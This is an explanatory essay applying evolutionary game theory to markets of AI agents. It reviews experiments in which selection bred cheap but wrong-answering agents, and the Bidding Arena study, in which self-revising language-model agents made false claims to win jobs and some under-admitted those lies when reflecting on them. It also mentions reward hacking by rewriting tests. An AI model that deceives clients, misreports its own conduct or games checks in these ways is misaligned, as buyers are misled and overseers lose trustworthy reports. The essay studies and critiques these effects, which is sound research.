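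As x goes from 0 to 1, 10x + 5 rises from 5 to 15. If d is below 0.2, the condition fails even when almost every agent is honest, so cheats always win. If d is above 0.6, the condition holds even when almost every agent cheats, so honest agents always win. If d is between 0.2 and 0.6, honest agents win only if their starting share is above the tipping point, x = 0.3/d − 0.5.

| Detection probability d | Honest share above which honesty spreads |
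|---|---|
| below 0.2 | no share is high enough |
| 0.25 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| above 0.6 | any share above zero |

Suppose d = 0.25. If 80% of sellers are honest, the price is 8 and an honest agent earns 5. A cheat keeps the price three times out of four, which is worth 6 on average, and loses 1.25 in expected penalties, so it earns 4.75. If only 60% are honest, the price is 6 and an honest agent earns 3, while a cheat earns 4.5 − 1.25 = 3.25. Cheats earn more than honest agents in the second market, even though the checks and the penalty are the same, because a cheat that is caught forfeits a lower price.

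Cheats cause harm by reducing how much of the work gets done. Each honest sale creates a gain of 7, and once cheats take over, the price falls to zero and the whole gain is lost. Buyers who know x do not overpay on average, even when cheats are common.

Keeping a market honest takes less checking than making it honest again. The detection probability must be above 0.21 when 90% of sellers are honest, but above 0.5 when 10% are.

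The result also depends on the penalty for being caught. If an exposed operator can relist the same agent under a new name and pay nothing, the condition becomes 10dx > 3. Even in an almost fully honest market, honesty then survives only if d is above 0.3. A few honest sellers cannot spread among cheats even if buyers check every sale, because the price is too low to cover the cost of the work. With a penalty of 25, honesty can survive in a mostly honest market if d is above 0.086, and can spread from any starting share if d is above 0.12.

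The price of 10x is a simplification because it leaves out the money that checks will save buyers. If buyers took this saving into account, they could afford to pay 10x/(1 − d(1 − x)). The limits of 0.2 and 0.6 would stay the same, but the tipping point at d = 0.25 would fall from 70% to about 64%.

### When each strategy does best while rare

Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a strategy's payoff depends on how common each strategy is in the population. In the market above, frequency dependence reinforces whichever strategy is already common. A larger honest share raises the price, so cheats have more to lose. Traulsen and Hauert use "bistability" for the middle range, where all-honest and all-cheating populations are both stable, and "dominance" for the ranges where one strategy always wins.

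The opposite pattern, coexistence, arises when each strategy does better while it is rare. Suppose buyers check more when they hear about more fraud, so that d = 0.8 × (1 − x). Honesty spreads when almost everyone cheats, because d is close to 0.8, and cheating spreads when almost everyone is honest, because hardly anyone checks. The market settles at an honest share of about 68%, with a detection probability of about 0.25. Cheats remain because buyers check less as fraud declines; if buyers had instead kept the detection probability at 0.25, a market that started at 80% honest would have become entirely honest.

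### When a population can resist newcomers

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy in 1973. Roughly, it is a strategy that a small number of newcomers with a different strategy cannot displace once everyone has adopted it. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the exact definition. Let E(A, B) be the expected payoff of strategy A against strategy B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, either

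- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

Under the first condition, a newcomer earns less than a resident when dealing with residents. If they earn the same, the second condition requires a resident to earn more than a newcomer when dealing with newcomers.

In the sellers' market, when all the other agents are honest, an honest agent earns 7 and a cheat earns 10 − 15d. Honesty is therefore evolutionarily stable if d is above 0.2. When all the others cheat, an honest agent earns −3 and a cheat earns −5d, so cheating is evolutionarily stable if d is below 0.6. Both strategies are stable when d is between 0.2 and 0.6.

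At exactly d = 0.2, a cheat among honest agents earns 7, the same as they do, so the second condition applies. Among cheats, an honest agent earns −3 and a cheat earns −1, so honesty fails that condition and any cheats that enter will slowly take over.

Evolutionary stability protects only against small invasions. Hofbauer and Sigmund use the term "invasion barrier" for the largest share of newcomers that a population can resist. For the honest market with d = 0.25, the barrier is 30%. Mutants in nature usually start out rare, so they would have difficulty crossing it. Software is easier to copy, so one operator could push the market past the barrier by listing enough copies of a cheating agent at once.

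### Selection intensity and luck

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. In a smaller one, a less successful strategy can spread by chance, and how often this happens depends on how closely people follow differences in payoff. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, studied this with the Fermi rule, which Willis and colleagues also used to simulate users copying one another. The rule gives the probability of copying another strategy as 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is that strategy's lead in payoff and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, payoffs make no difference and the probability is always 50%. As β grows, people copy the better performer almost every time, even if its lead is small. In the market with d = 0.25 and 80% honest sellers, honest agents earn 0.25 more than cheats. A cheat's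 operator who compares the two has a 56% chance of copying the honest agent if β = 1, and a 92% chance if β = 10. β is probably high where everyone consults a ranking, and low where people rely on occasional word of mouth.

In a very large population, β affects the speed of change but not its direction. At β = 1, a comparison between an honest agent and a cheat moves the market towards honesty 56% of the time and away from it 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. At β = 10, the difference is 85 points, so the market becomes honest about seven times as fast, but the tipping point is still 70%.

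In a small population, β also affects which strategy wins. Consider a market with d = 0.25, 19 honest sellers and one cheat, in which operators keep comparing and copying until all the sellers are alike. If payoffs made no difference, cheating would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of taking over. The method of Traulsen and colleagues gives it a chance of 5.3% at β = 0.1, 2.2% at β = 1, and about three in a billion at β = 10. Strong selection therefore makes cheating much less likely to take over a market that is already honest. At β = 0.1, cheating is slightly more likely to take over than if payoffs made no difference, even though honesty is evolutionarily stable.

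Strong selection also keeps a dishonest market dishonest. At β = 1, a single honest seller among 19 cheats has less than a two-in-a-million chance of taking over. If a newcomer with the other strategy occasionally enters, an honest market will turn dishonest thousands of times more readily than a dishonest one turns honest, so over a long period the market will be dishonest almost all the time.

When the detection probability d is 0.3, the tipping point is 50%. Above 0.3, the honest state is harder to overturn than the dishonest one. In theory, honesty is stable against rare cheats once d is just above 0.2, but in a market affected by newcomers and luck, d must exceed 0.3 for honesty to prevail in the long run.

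### Selection against revealing one's intentions

Selection can favour the cheats in the market, who make false claims, and it can also work against agents that reveal the truth about themselves. Maynard Smith analysed contests in which two animals display at each other until one gives up. The winner gets a prize worth v, and both animals lose more fitness the longer the contest lasts.

No fixed giving-up time is evolutionarily stable. An opponent that stays slightly longer will win with little extra loss, and if staying for the fixed time loses an animal more than half the value of the prize, an opponent does better by leaving at once than by staying as long. In the stable strategy, an animal picks its time at random from an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most likely, and the average loss it is prepared to accept equals the value of the prize. For a prize worth 10,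 each side actually loses 5 on average by waiting and wins half the time, so the average net gain is zero.

Maynard Smith then considered whether a contestant should let its opponent know how long it intends to stay. If opponents believed every announcement, all contestants would claim that they would never leave. Even a truthful announcement does not help, because an opponent that learns of a limit below v can outlast the announcer, and one that learns of a higher limit can carry on as if it had heard nothing. He concluded that selection would oppose any display that revealed an animal's intentions. As evidence, he cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, in which eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

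When two AI agents each wait for the other to give up a shared server, an agent that reveals how long it will wait will do worse than one that conceals it, so operators who copy successful agents will tend to copy concealment. This conclusion applies when nothing about the contestants is visible in advance. It does not cover contests of strength, such as pushing matches between deer, where the stronger animal wins.

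Agents can avoid most of the waste by using a public fact to settle the contest. For example, whoever arrived first stays and the latecomer leaves at once. Maynard Smith showed that this convention is evolutionarily stable even if arriving first gives no advantage in the contest, as long as first arrivals, if challenged, would hold out until they had lost more than the prize's value, v. If the prize is worth 10 and each agent is equally likely to be first, each earns 5 on average instead of zero. A reliable record of who asked first might be enough for the two agents at the server to follow this convention.

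### When it pays to harm a rival

An agent can also gain an advantage by damaging a competitor, for instance by filing false complaints about it. Selection depends on how an agent does compared with others, so a competitor's loss can help it as much as its own gain. Selection can therefore favour an agent that files false complaints even when they lower its own earnings, which an agent that maximises its earnings would not do.

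Suppose that an act costs its author k and costs one rival h, in a population of N agents. The average payoff of the other N − 1 agents falls by h/(N − 1). The author improves its relative position only if this exceeds k, which means

h > k(N − 1)

If a false complaint lowers the filer's payoff by 1 and a rival's by 3, selection favours filing it in a population of two or three agents, because the filer loses less than the other agents do on average. With four agents, the filer's loss equals that average. With twenty, the rival would have to lose more than 19 for the filer to gain an advantage. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that evolutionarily stable players in finite populations act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and do so more the smaller the population is.

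The result can be very inefficient. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 2. A player always earns more by choosing A, whatever the other does, but a player who chooses B against A earns more than the opponent. If selection depends on who earned more, it favours B, and once both players choose B, they get nothing.

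Adding a third player changes this. If two A players and one B player all play each other, the B player averages 2 per game. Each A player gets 4 from the other A player and 1 from the B player, an average of 2.5, so the B player now does worse.

Biologists usually call such harm spite, but Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that it is selfish, because the individual causing it benefits when its rivals compete less effectively. They derive the same condition for the behaviour to spread, so the disagreement is only about classification. Their model applies equally to a small "economic neighbourhood" within a larger population, where N counts only the agents that compete with each other. If a platform hosts a million agents but keeps the best of every three that bid for the same kind of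 job, N is three.

The size of the group in which agents compare payoffs can therefore matter more than the size of the population. John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz made this explicit in 2003 with a modified replicator equation, which *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes. The standard equation compares each agent's payoff with the population average, which rules out spite. In the modified equation, selection depends on the payoff difference between two agents that have just interacted. Strategy B from the example would then spread in a population of any size, because it earns more than A whenever the two meet.

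Imitation in a network can have a similar effect. In the model of *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, agents choose whom to visit and compare their average payoffs per interaction. Suppose two ordinary agents earn 1 each when they meet, while a spiteful agent earns 0.9 and leaves its partner 0.2. A partner with three other interactions, all with ordinary agents, averages 0.8, so the spiteful agent appears more successful and the partner may copy it. With eleven such interactions, the partner would average about 0.93 and have no reason to switch. So agents with few interactions are the most likely to copy an agent that has harmed them.

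Some harmful behaviour can spread in somewhat larger groups if it acts through a shared environment. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* describes a model in which individuals damage the environment that others will use later, even though doing so leaves them worse off. This behaviour could evolve in local populations of 50.

Relative payoffs also affect whether disputes end peacefully. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) applied Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as the countries of one region. They found that evolutionarily stable players choose to fight over some peaceful divisions that players in an ordinary equilibrium would accept. Private information about strength, the cause of fights in Fearon's account, is therefore not the only reason players turn down a settlement that would leave both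 better off.

### What the equations leave out

Replicator dynamics can only change the shares of strategies that already exist. Traulsen and Hauert call them "non-innovative" because a strategy that dies out never returns. Agents that rewrite their own prompts, however, like those in the bidding arena of Ying and colleagues, can both invent new ways to mislead and rediscover honest methods that had disappeared from the market.

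Most agents also have more than two possible strategies. For example, an agent could do the work only when a check seems likely. With three or more strategies, there may be no evolutionarily stable one. Maynard Smith reports a computer simulation of such a game in which the population kept cycling. A market that behaved this way could alternate between honest and dishonest periods, so a single measurement would be of little use for predicting its direction.

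Buyers in the sellers' market never remember a seller, so the model leaves out repeated dealings and reputation. It also lets operators copy honesty on its own, whereas in practice they copy a whole prompt or model, along with its other traits. Finally, sellers cannot leave the market. When everyone cheats and d is 0.25, each seller loses 1.25 per sale, so real operators would soon withdraw, and the market would close much as Akerlof's does.

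The model also keeps d fixed, but d may fall as cheats get better at hiding or rise as buyers get better tools. Near a tipping point, a small change in d can decide the outcome. A market with 80% honest sellers becomes fully honest if d stays at 0.25, but if more convincing false reports reduce d to 0.23, the tipping point rises to just above 80% and the cheats take over.

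## Can selection produce harm that no agent intends?

In the sellers' market, saving effort and cheating the buyer were the same act by definition. Real operators copy an agent with all its traits, so selecting for a harmless trait can also spread a harmful one. Pilgrim and colleagues produced this effect in their arithmetic markets. The agents became cheaper to run, and by the end they gave the wrong answer nine times out of ten, although no agent knew how it earned its money.

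### How the arithmetic markets worked

In each run, all twenty agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their first prompts were reworded versions of a single text, which told the model that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number. The same model reworded the text, following instructions that allowed it to change the structure, framing and constraints and did not mention money, accuracy or length.

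In every round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They had no calculator, and the researchers had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so an agent could work through the problem only by writing the steps in its reply. A run lasted 25 rounds, and each round went as follows:

1. Every agent earned 100 units for submitting an answer, right or wrong.
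2. In the accuracy market, an agent paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, it paid 1 unit for each token it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, and AI companies charge by the token), but nothing for being wrong.
3. Agents that had used up their starting balance of 1,000 units left, and new agents with reworded copies of the most profitable prompts took their places.

At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets. In the accuracy market, it got 37% of its answers right and lost 215 units per round. In the token market, it wrote 309 tokens and lost 209 units. At either rate, an agent went bankrupt in its fifth round. To break even, it needed to get 80% of its answers right in the accuracy market, or write no more than 100 tokens in the token market.

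The model that reworded the prompts had no more information about the payment rule or the results than the agents had, so no part of the system could plan for the market it was in.

The researchers also ran a neutral control with copying and variation but no selection. This version had no money, and in each round the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts. They ran each of the three versions ten times, with the same ten sets of problems.

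### What happened to accuracy

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest family's share of the final population | 47% | 93% | 32% |

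Both markets selected for what they priced, but accuracy also fell by almost three quarters in the token market, where correct and wrong answers earned the same amount. The average agent was still losing 60 units per round in the last round, so agents were still under pressure to write less when the experiment ended.

The prompts are in plain English, so it is easy to see what the agents inherited. Late prompts in the accuracy market contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator". The token-market fragments that Pilgrim and colleagues quote contain instructions to answer without any working, and none to answer wrongly, but the model could rarely multiply five-digit numbers without working.

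### How the neutral control separates selection from biased copying

A population can change even if no variant has an advantage, because copying may be biased. For example, a model that rewords a short prompt may tend to add detail, and more detailed prompts may lead to longer and better answers. In the neutral runs, the control used to measure this bias, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points and token use also rose. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117 and p = 0.129). But with only ten runs, this is weak evidence that the copying was unbiased, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias.

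An upward bias would mean that selection had a smaller effect in the accuracy market than the change in accuracy suggests, and a larger effect in the token market. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the control, so biased copying may account for about half of the rise. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the control. If rewording tends to make agents more accurate, selection had to offset that tendency as well as produce the 27-point fall.

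The control also matches the token market best, because the two replaced almost the same number of agents, so any bias had about as many chances to affect the results. The accuracy market replaced fewer than half as many, so the control probably overstates how much of that market's improvement came from rewording. In statistical tests against the control, three of the four changes were attributable to selection, and the exception was the rise in token use in the accuracy market.

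The family trees support the same conclusion. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the entire final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Both versions replaced agents at the same rate, so luck alone is unlikely to explain this difference. The loss of most families is not in itself evidence of selection, because even in the neutral runs only about seven of the twenty founders had descendants at the end.

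### Correlated traits and the Lande–Arnold equation

Biologists call traits correlated if they tend to change together. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The measurement of selection on correlated characters*, showed how to measure selection on several such traits at once. For two traits, their framework predicts the change in each trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in trait 1 = G₁₁ × β₁ + G₁₂ × β₂

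change in trait 2 = G₁₂ × β₁ + G₂₂ × β₂

β₁ is the selection pressure on trait 1, meaning how strongly success depends on that trait when the other stays the same. G₁₁ and G₂₂ measure how much heritable variation each trait has. G₁₂ is the genetic covariance, which measures how far the heritable parts of the two traits vary together. If selection acts only on trait 1, then β₂ is zero and

change in trait 2 = G₁₂ × β₁

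*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) applies the equation to Arnold's study of Californian garter snakes. Inland snakes have about 16 more body vertebrae and 9.7 more tail vertebrae than coastal snakes. The genetic covariance between the two counts is 11.35, and the estimated cumulative selection pressure on body vertebrae is 0.414. Multiplying them gives 4.7, so selection on the body accounts for nearly half of the difference in the tail. The calculation assumes that selection caused the whole difference and that the covariances stayed constant.

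In the token market, trait 1 is token use and trait 2 is accuracy. The pressure on token use is negative and the covariance is positive, so accuracy falls. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was 0.78 in the neutral runs, which indicates that the link comes from the model rather than the markets. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so if both traits are equally heritable and 0.82 is also the correlation between their heritable parts, selection that lowers token use by one standard deviation will lower accuracy by 0.82 standard deviations.

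The second assumption matters because the 0.82 correlation describes how the agents behaved, not what they passed on. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) stresses the difference between selection on visible traits and the inherited response to it. These agents differed only in their prompts, so much of the correlation is probably heritable, although luck and rewording of the prompts weaken it.

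The equation predicts the direction of the change better than its size. For every 100 tokens added, accuracy rose by about 44 points in the accuracy market and 40 in the control. For every 100 tokens removed in the token market, accuracy fell by 18. A straight line cannot fit all three figures, partly because accuracy started at 37% and had less room to fall than to rise.

### When a trait falls even though it is rewarded

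An indirect effect can cancel out direct selection on a trait. Lande and Arnold examined bugs collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive and 55 dead. Among bugs that were otherwise alike, those with a larger thorax were more likely to survive. But bugs with a larger thorax also tended to have larger wings, which made survival less likely. The direct effect on thorax size was +0.58 standard deviations, and the indirect effect through the wings was about −0.53. Two smaller indirect effects outweighed the remaining difference, and the survivors' thoraxes were, if anything, slightly smaller than average.

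A market that paid for accuracy and charged for tokens could have the same problem. If accuracy and token use were equally heritable and had an inherited correlation of 0.82, accuracy would fall whenever selection for accuracy was less than 82% as strong as selection against token use, both measured per standard deviation. A modest bonus for correct answers might therefore only slow the decline. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run such a market but suggest it as a follow-up.

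### Why shorter answers are less accurate

Language models solve many problems more reliably when they write out the steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested 31 prompts that shorten a model's working, such as "Be concise" or "Only use numbers or equations". On three sets of mathematics problems, most prompts fell close to a single curve relating length to accuracy, regardless of their style. For each question, a model was usually right if its reply was longer than a certain number of tokens and wrong if it was shorter. This rule correctly classified about 90% or more of the answers as right or wrong.

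As replies get shorter, accuracy barely falls at first and then drops steeply. On one set of problems, GPT-4o used 586 tokens and was right 81% of the time. When told not to use proper grammar, it used 189 tokens and was right 79% of the time. When told to give only the answer, it used 10 tokens and its accuracy fell to 42%. The models tested are now old, but the pattern suggests that pressure to save tokens does little damage until replies become shorter than the problem requires.

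The low payment in the token market made such damage likely. At 100 units per answer, only agents that wrote 100 tokens or fewer could cover their costs, while the highly accurate agents in the other market wrote 443 on average. If an answer had earned 500 units, those agents would have made a profit in the token market too. Few agents would have gone bankrupt, and the population would have changed little.

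A milder version of the problem has occurred in a commercial product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added to its coding assistant's prompt on April 16, 2026, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. Although engineers chose the prompt and no selection took place, the case shows that saving tokens can lower quality in ways that a developer's own tests miss at first.

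### How this differs from reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a specified reward without doing the task it was meant to encourage. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. The token market's cheap, useless answers look similar. But a reward hacker changes its behaviour in response to its reward, while each agent in this market kept the same prompt for as long as it took part.

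A simple accuracy test would reveal the problem immediately. Retraining a few agents to be more honest would not help, because none of them is dishonest. The remedy is to change what the market pays for or which prompts it copies.

The distinction is less clear for the system as a whole. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their design resembles an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the best candidates. Their measure of success was profit, so in this sense the market did optimise a badly chosen target. They also note that the outcome resembles the selfish behaviour predicted in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, except that no agent was pursuing its own interest.

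### Similar effects in science and farming

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes the same process among human researchers. In its simulation, laboratories that put more effort into each study publish fewer false findings but also complete fewer studies. Laboratories with many publications are more likely to pass their methods on to new laboratories. Every researcher in the model is honest, yet effort declines over time and the share of false findings rises. As real-world evidence, the paper collects 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. For small effects in the social and behavioural sciences, power averaged 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite decades of advice to increase it.

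Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and confirmed the main result. They also found a programming error. Because of it, a laboratory's tendency to repeat earlier studies had no effect on its success, yet the tendency still rose over time. It started at 1% and could not go below zero, so random changes could raise it much further than they could lower it. A neutral control, which is a run without selection, would have shown the same rise and revealed that selection was not the cause.

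Animal breeders selecting for one trait have caused serious harm through correlated traits they had no reason to want. According to *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, more than twenty years of selection for egg production in one commercial line of hens raised production significantly. Over the same period, deaths from aggressive pecking and cannibalism among hens with untrimmed beaks increased about tenfold.

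### Other unpriced traits in AI systems

Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were linked. Less obvious links would worry a market designer more, and research on training has found several. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth also became more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models trained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Both studies examined changes in individual models, not selection in a population, so they show that language models have correlated traits but not that markets select on them.

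Bankruptcy and replacement can also have good results. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid for the right to act on a task, and those that bid more than their work earns go bankrupt. According to a theorem in the paper, surviving bids move towards the value of the best available specialist if similar situations keep recurring and payoffs are stable. Both systems remove unprofitable agents, but they differ in whether profit depends on doing the task well.

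### How far the result extends

The experiment used one model and one kind of problem. The researchers chose five-digit numbers so that accuracy could move in either direction, and they used a pilot to adjust the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. An easier task that needs no written working might show no loss of accuracy. The agents never traded or communicated, so the experiment did not test what happens when they can also react to each other. The two markets differ in both their fines and their charges, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either. This matters less for the collapse in accuracy, which is clear from the token market and the control alone. Pilgrim and colleagues present the study as a demonstration that such evolution can happen, and they have published the code, prompts and transcripts for others to test.

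The most artificial feature is that customers keep paying for answers that are wrong 90% of the time, since anyone with a calculator would notice and stop. According to the paper, poor agents are less likely to succeed where customers verify the work, but in some fields verification is impossible or nobody does it. For example, a client cannot check a translation into a language she cannot read. Such cases can involve information asymmetry, although the seller, like the operators of the bookkeeping agents, may not know whether the work is correct either.

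The experiment's own averages give an idea of how much checking would be enough. Suppose a market charges for tokens and contains two kinds of agent, a thorough one that writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, and a silent one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. The silent agent saves 283 units per answer but makes 0.84 more errors. If customers check a share c of the answers and fine the agent 500 for each error they find, the thorough agent earns more only if

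c × 500 × 0.84 > 283

so customers would have to check more than 67% of the answers. With a fine of 5,000, they would have to check only 7%. The calculation leaves out agents that write just enough to get the answer right, which could do better than both.

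## What happens when agents compete before a judge who cannot check their claims?

The token market paid its agents for any answer, so they had nothing to gain by misleading a customer. But most sellers have to persuade someone. In two recent experiments, language-model agents competed for the approval of a judge who could read what they wrote but not check whether it was true. In both, the agents became more persuasive and usually made more false claims. Neither experiment shows how much the false claims contributed to the agents' success or tests what would happen if the judge could check them.

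### The Bidding Arena

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Bidding Arena, where two agents compete for 50 jobs. Each bidder has a private profile that lists its real skills, costs and delivery time. The client sees only the bids. GPT-4o plays the client and, separately, an auditor that compares every statement with the bidder's profile and counts the false claims. The auditor has no influence on who wins.

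Six models took part. In one setting, the prompt allowed them to misrepresent themselves if that helped them win. In the other, it told them to highlight their strengths and did not mention deception.

The researchers then let one of the two bidders revise its own prompt. After a session, the agent learned whether it had won and what the client thought. It wrote an analysis of the result and used it to rewrite the prompt. In the neutral version, the agent could change its approach in any way.

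The table gives the results for the setting that did not mention deception. Deception density is the share of an agent's turns that contain at least one false claim.

| Model | Win rate, before → after | Deception density, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 → 0.36 | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.90 → 0.96 |
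| Grok 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.48 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.88 → 0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.02 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.88 → 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.84 → 0.92 |

Over 50 jobs, GPT-5's improvement amounts to going from 3 wins to 24, which is far too large to be luck. Results were similar when the prompt allowed deception. For example, Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56 and its density from 0.70 to 0.82.

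### Many more wins, few more lies

Ying and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of deception, although all six models already made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before any revision. At that stage, they nearly always lost. Revision added 0.12 to 0.48 false claims per session to an initial average of at least three, while win rates rose at least fourfold. DeepSeek had the largest increase in false claims per session but the smallest increase in win rate. The agents probably learned something besides lying more often, such as which promises the client wanted to hear. The study does not separate the effect of the lies' content from the effect of their number.

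The jobs seem to put honest bidders at a serious disadvantage. In the appendix's one full example, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. Bidder A, a junior developer, would charge as little as $3,500 but needs 21 days. Bidder B, a senior architect, needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The researchers designed the profiles so that neither bidder fits. The first criterion in the client's instructions is whether a bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so a bidder can meet this criterion only by lying, and nobody punishes a broken promise. This corresponds to a detection probability of zero in the sellers' market, at which cheats always win. The paper's claim that honest strategies remain viable does not fit this example, although the other 49 jobs may be different.

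The low starting win rates are also hard to interpret. They come from single-turn bidding, where each agent submits one proposal. The client is prompted to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 1. For every model they add up to 0.16 or less, so at least 84% of these contests had no winner. In multi-turn bidding, where the two agents debate, the win rates always add up to 1.

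The client may have rejected both bidders in most single-turn contests, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the client always chose a bidder in the "after" contests, an unrevised agent would win half the time against an equal rival, and GPT-5's win rate of 0.48 would be no improvement.

The density figures have a similar problem. If an agent speaks only once per session, its density should equal the share of sessions in which it made a false claim. GPT-5's initial figures were 0.64 and 0.94. They cannot both follow the paper's formulas, so part of the rise in density may come from a change in how the researchers measured it.

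The auditor's judgements are better supported. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and largely agreed with it about which turns were deceptive (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also chose the same winner as the client 96% of the time. Using GPT-4o in both roles therefore seems a smaller problem than the design of the jobs. But when the experts chose a winner, they had no better way than the client to check a bidder's promises.

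In multi-turn contests, bidders still made false claims in 80% to 100% of sessions, even though they could question each other. A rival can point out a contradiction, but it cannot check claims against the other bidder's profile because it has not seen it. Bidder B won at least 74% of the contests in five of the seven pairings, and the paper reports no runs in which the same two models swapped places. A model's win rate may therefore depend on its profile or the order of speaking as much as on its skill.

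### Did honest agents lose?

In a smaller experiment with ten jobs and three models, Ying and colleagues added advice to the revision step. One version told the agent not to lie because being caught would ruin its reputation, although nobody in the arena tracks reputations. The other encouraged deception and included the line "Ethics are secondary to victory."

Gemini won every contest after the advice to be honest, while Kimi won 90% after the advice to deceive. These win rates do not support the paper's subtitle, which ends "Deception Wins". But the experiment never compares lying agents with truthful ones, because the prompt allowed deception in all these runs and the agents advised to be honest still made false claims. After that advice, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision, though in only about 40% of their turns. Ying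 and colleagues interpret the high number as the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts false claims.

The transfer test has the same limitation. Agents revised their instructions after one job and then bid for the nine others. Without revision, they won 11% to 22% of the new contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them after the advice to deceive, and Qwen won 67% after the advice to be honest. That 67% is at least three times the rate without revision, although Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new tasks and honesty does not. Qwen won three more of the nine jobs with the deceptive strategy than with the honest one, but with one contest per job, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

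The agents' own reflections show many of the lies were deliberate. After neutral revision, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When the researchers asked agents to assess their own behaviour, those given neutral or honest advice admitted every deception the auditor had found. When given deceptive advice, Gemini admitted only 67% and Qwen 70%. In one reflection, Kimi called its misleading statements "bluffing" and a normal part of bargaining.

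### How self-evolution differs from selection

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that a few honest newcomers could not displace it. To test this, researchers could fill a market with deceptive agents, add a few honest ones, and let operators copy whichever agents win. In the Bidding Arena, however, an agent revised its instructions only once, and nobody copied or removed any agents.

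Only one bidder in each contest revised its instructions, so the results measure the advantage of adapting when the rival does not. This advantage may not last. If a client always hires one of two bidders, the average win rate is 50% whatever the bidders say. Once every bidder has learned the same tricks, none wins more often than before, but clients still get worse information.

Self-evolution and selection also differ in what drives the change. In the arena, an agent adopted its new instructions without first testing whether they worked better, so the direction of change depended on how the agent explained its result. An agent that blames a loss on its honesty will start to lie more, even if honesty had nothing to do with the loss. Selection does not depend on such explanations. In the arithmetic markets, the program copied the profitable prompts.

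For this reason, self-evolution can move agents towards deception even where it gives them no advantage, whereas selection favours deception only where it, or a trait that comes with it, is advantageous. *Your Agent May Misevolve* suggests several causes of such drift in single agents. Safety training may be shallow and wear off easily, repeated feedback may strengthen agents' focus on the goal at the expense of safety, and agents may trust their own past experience too much. An agent that rewrites its strategy after one lost bid, for example, is relying on little evidence.

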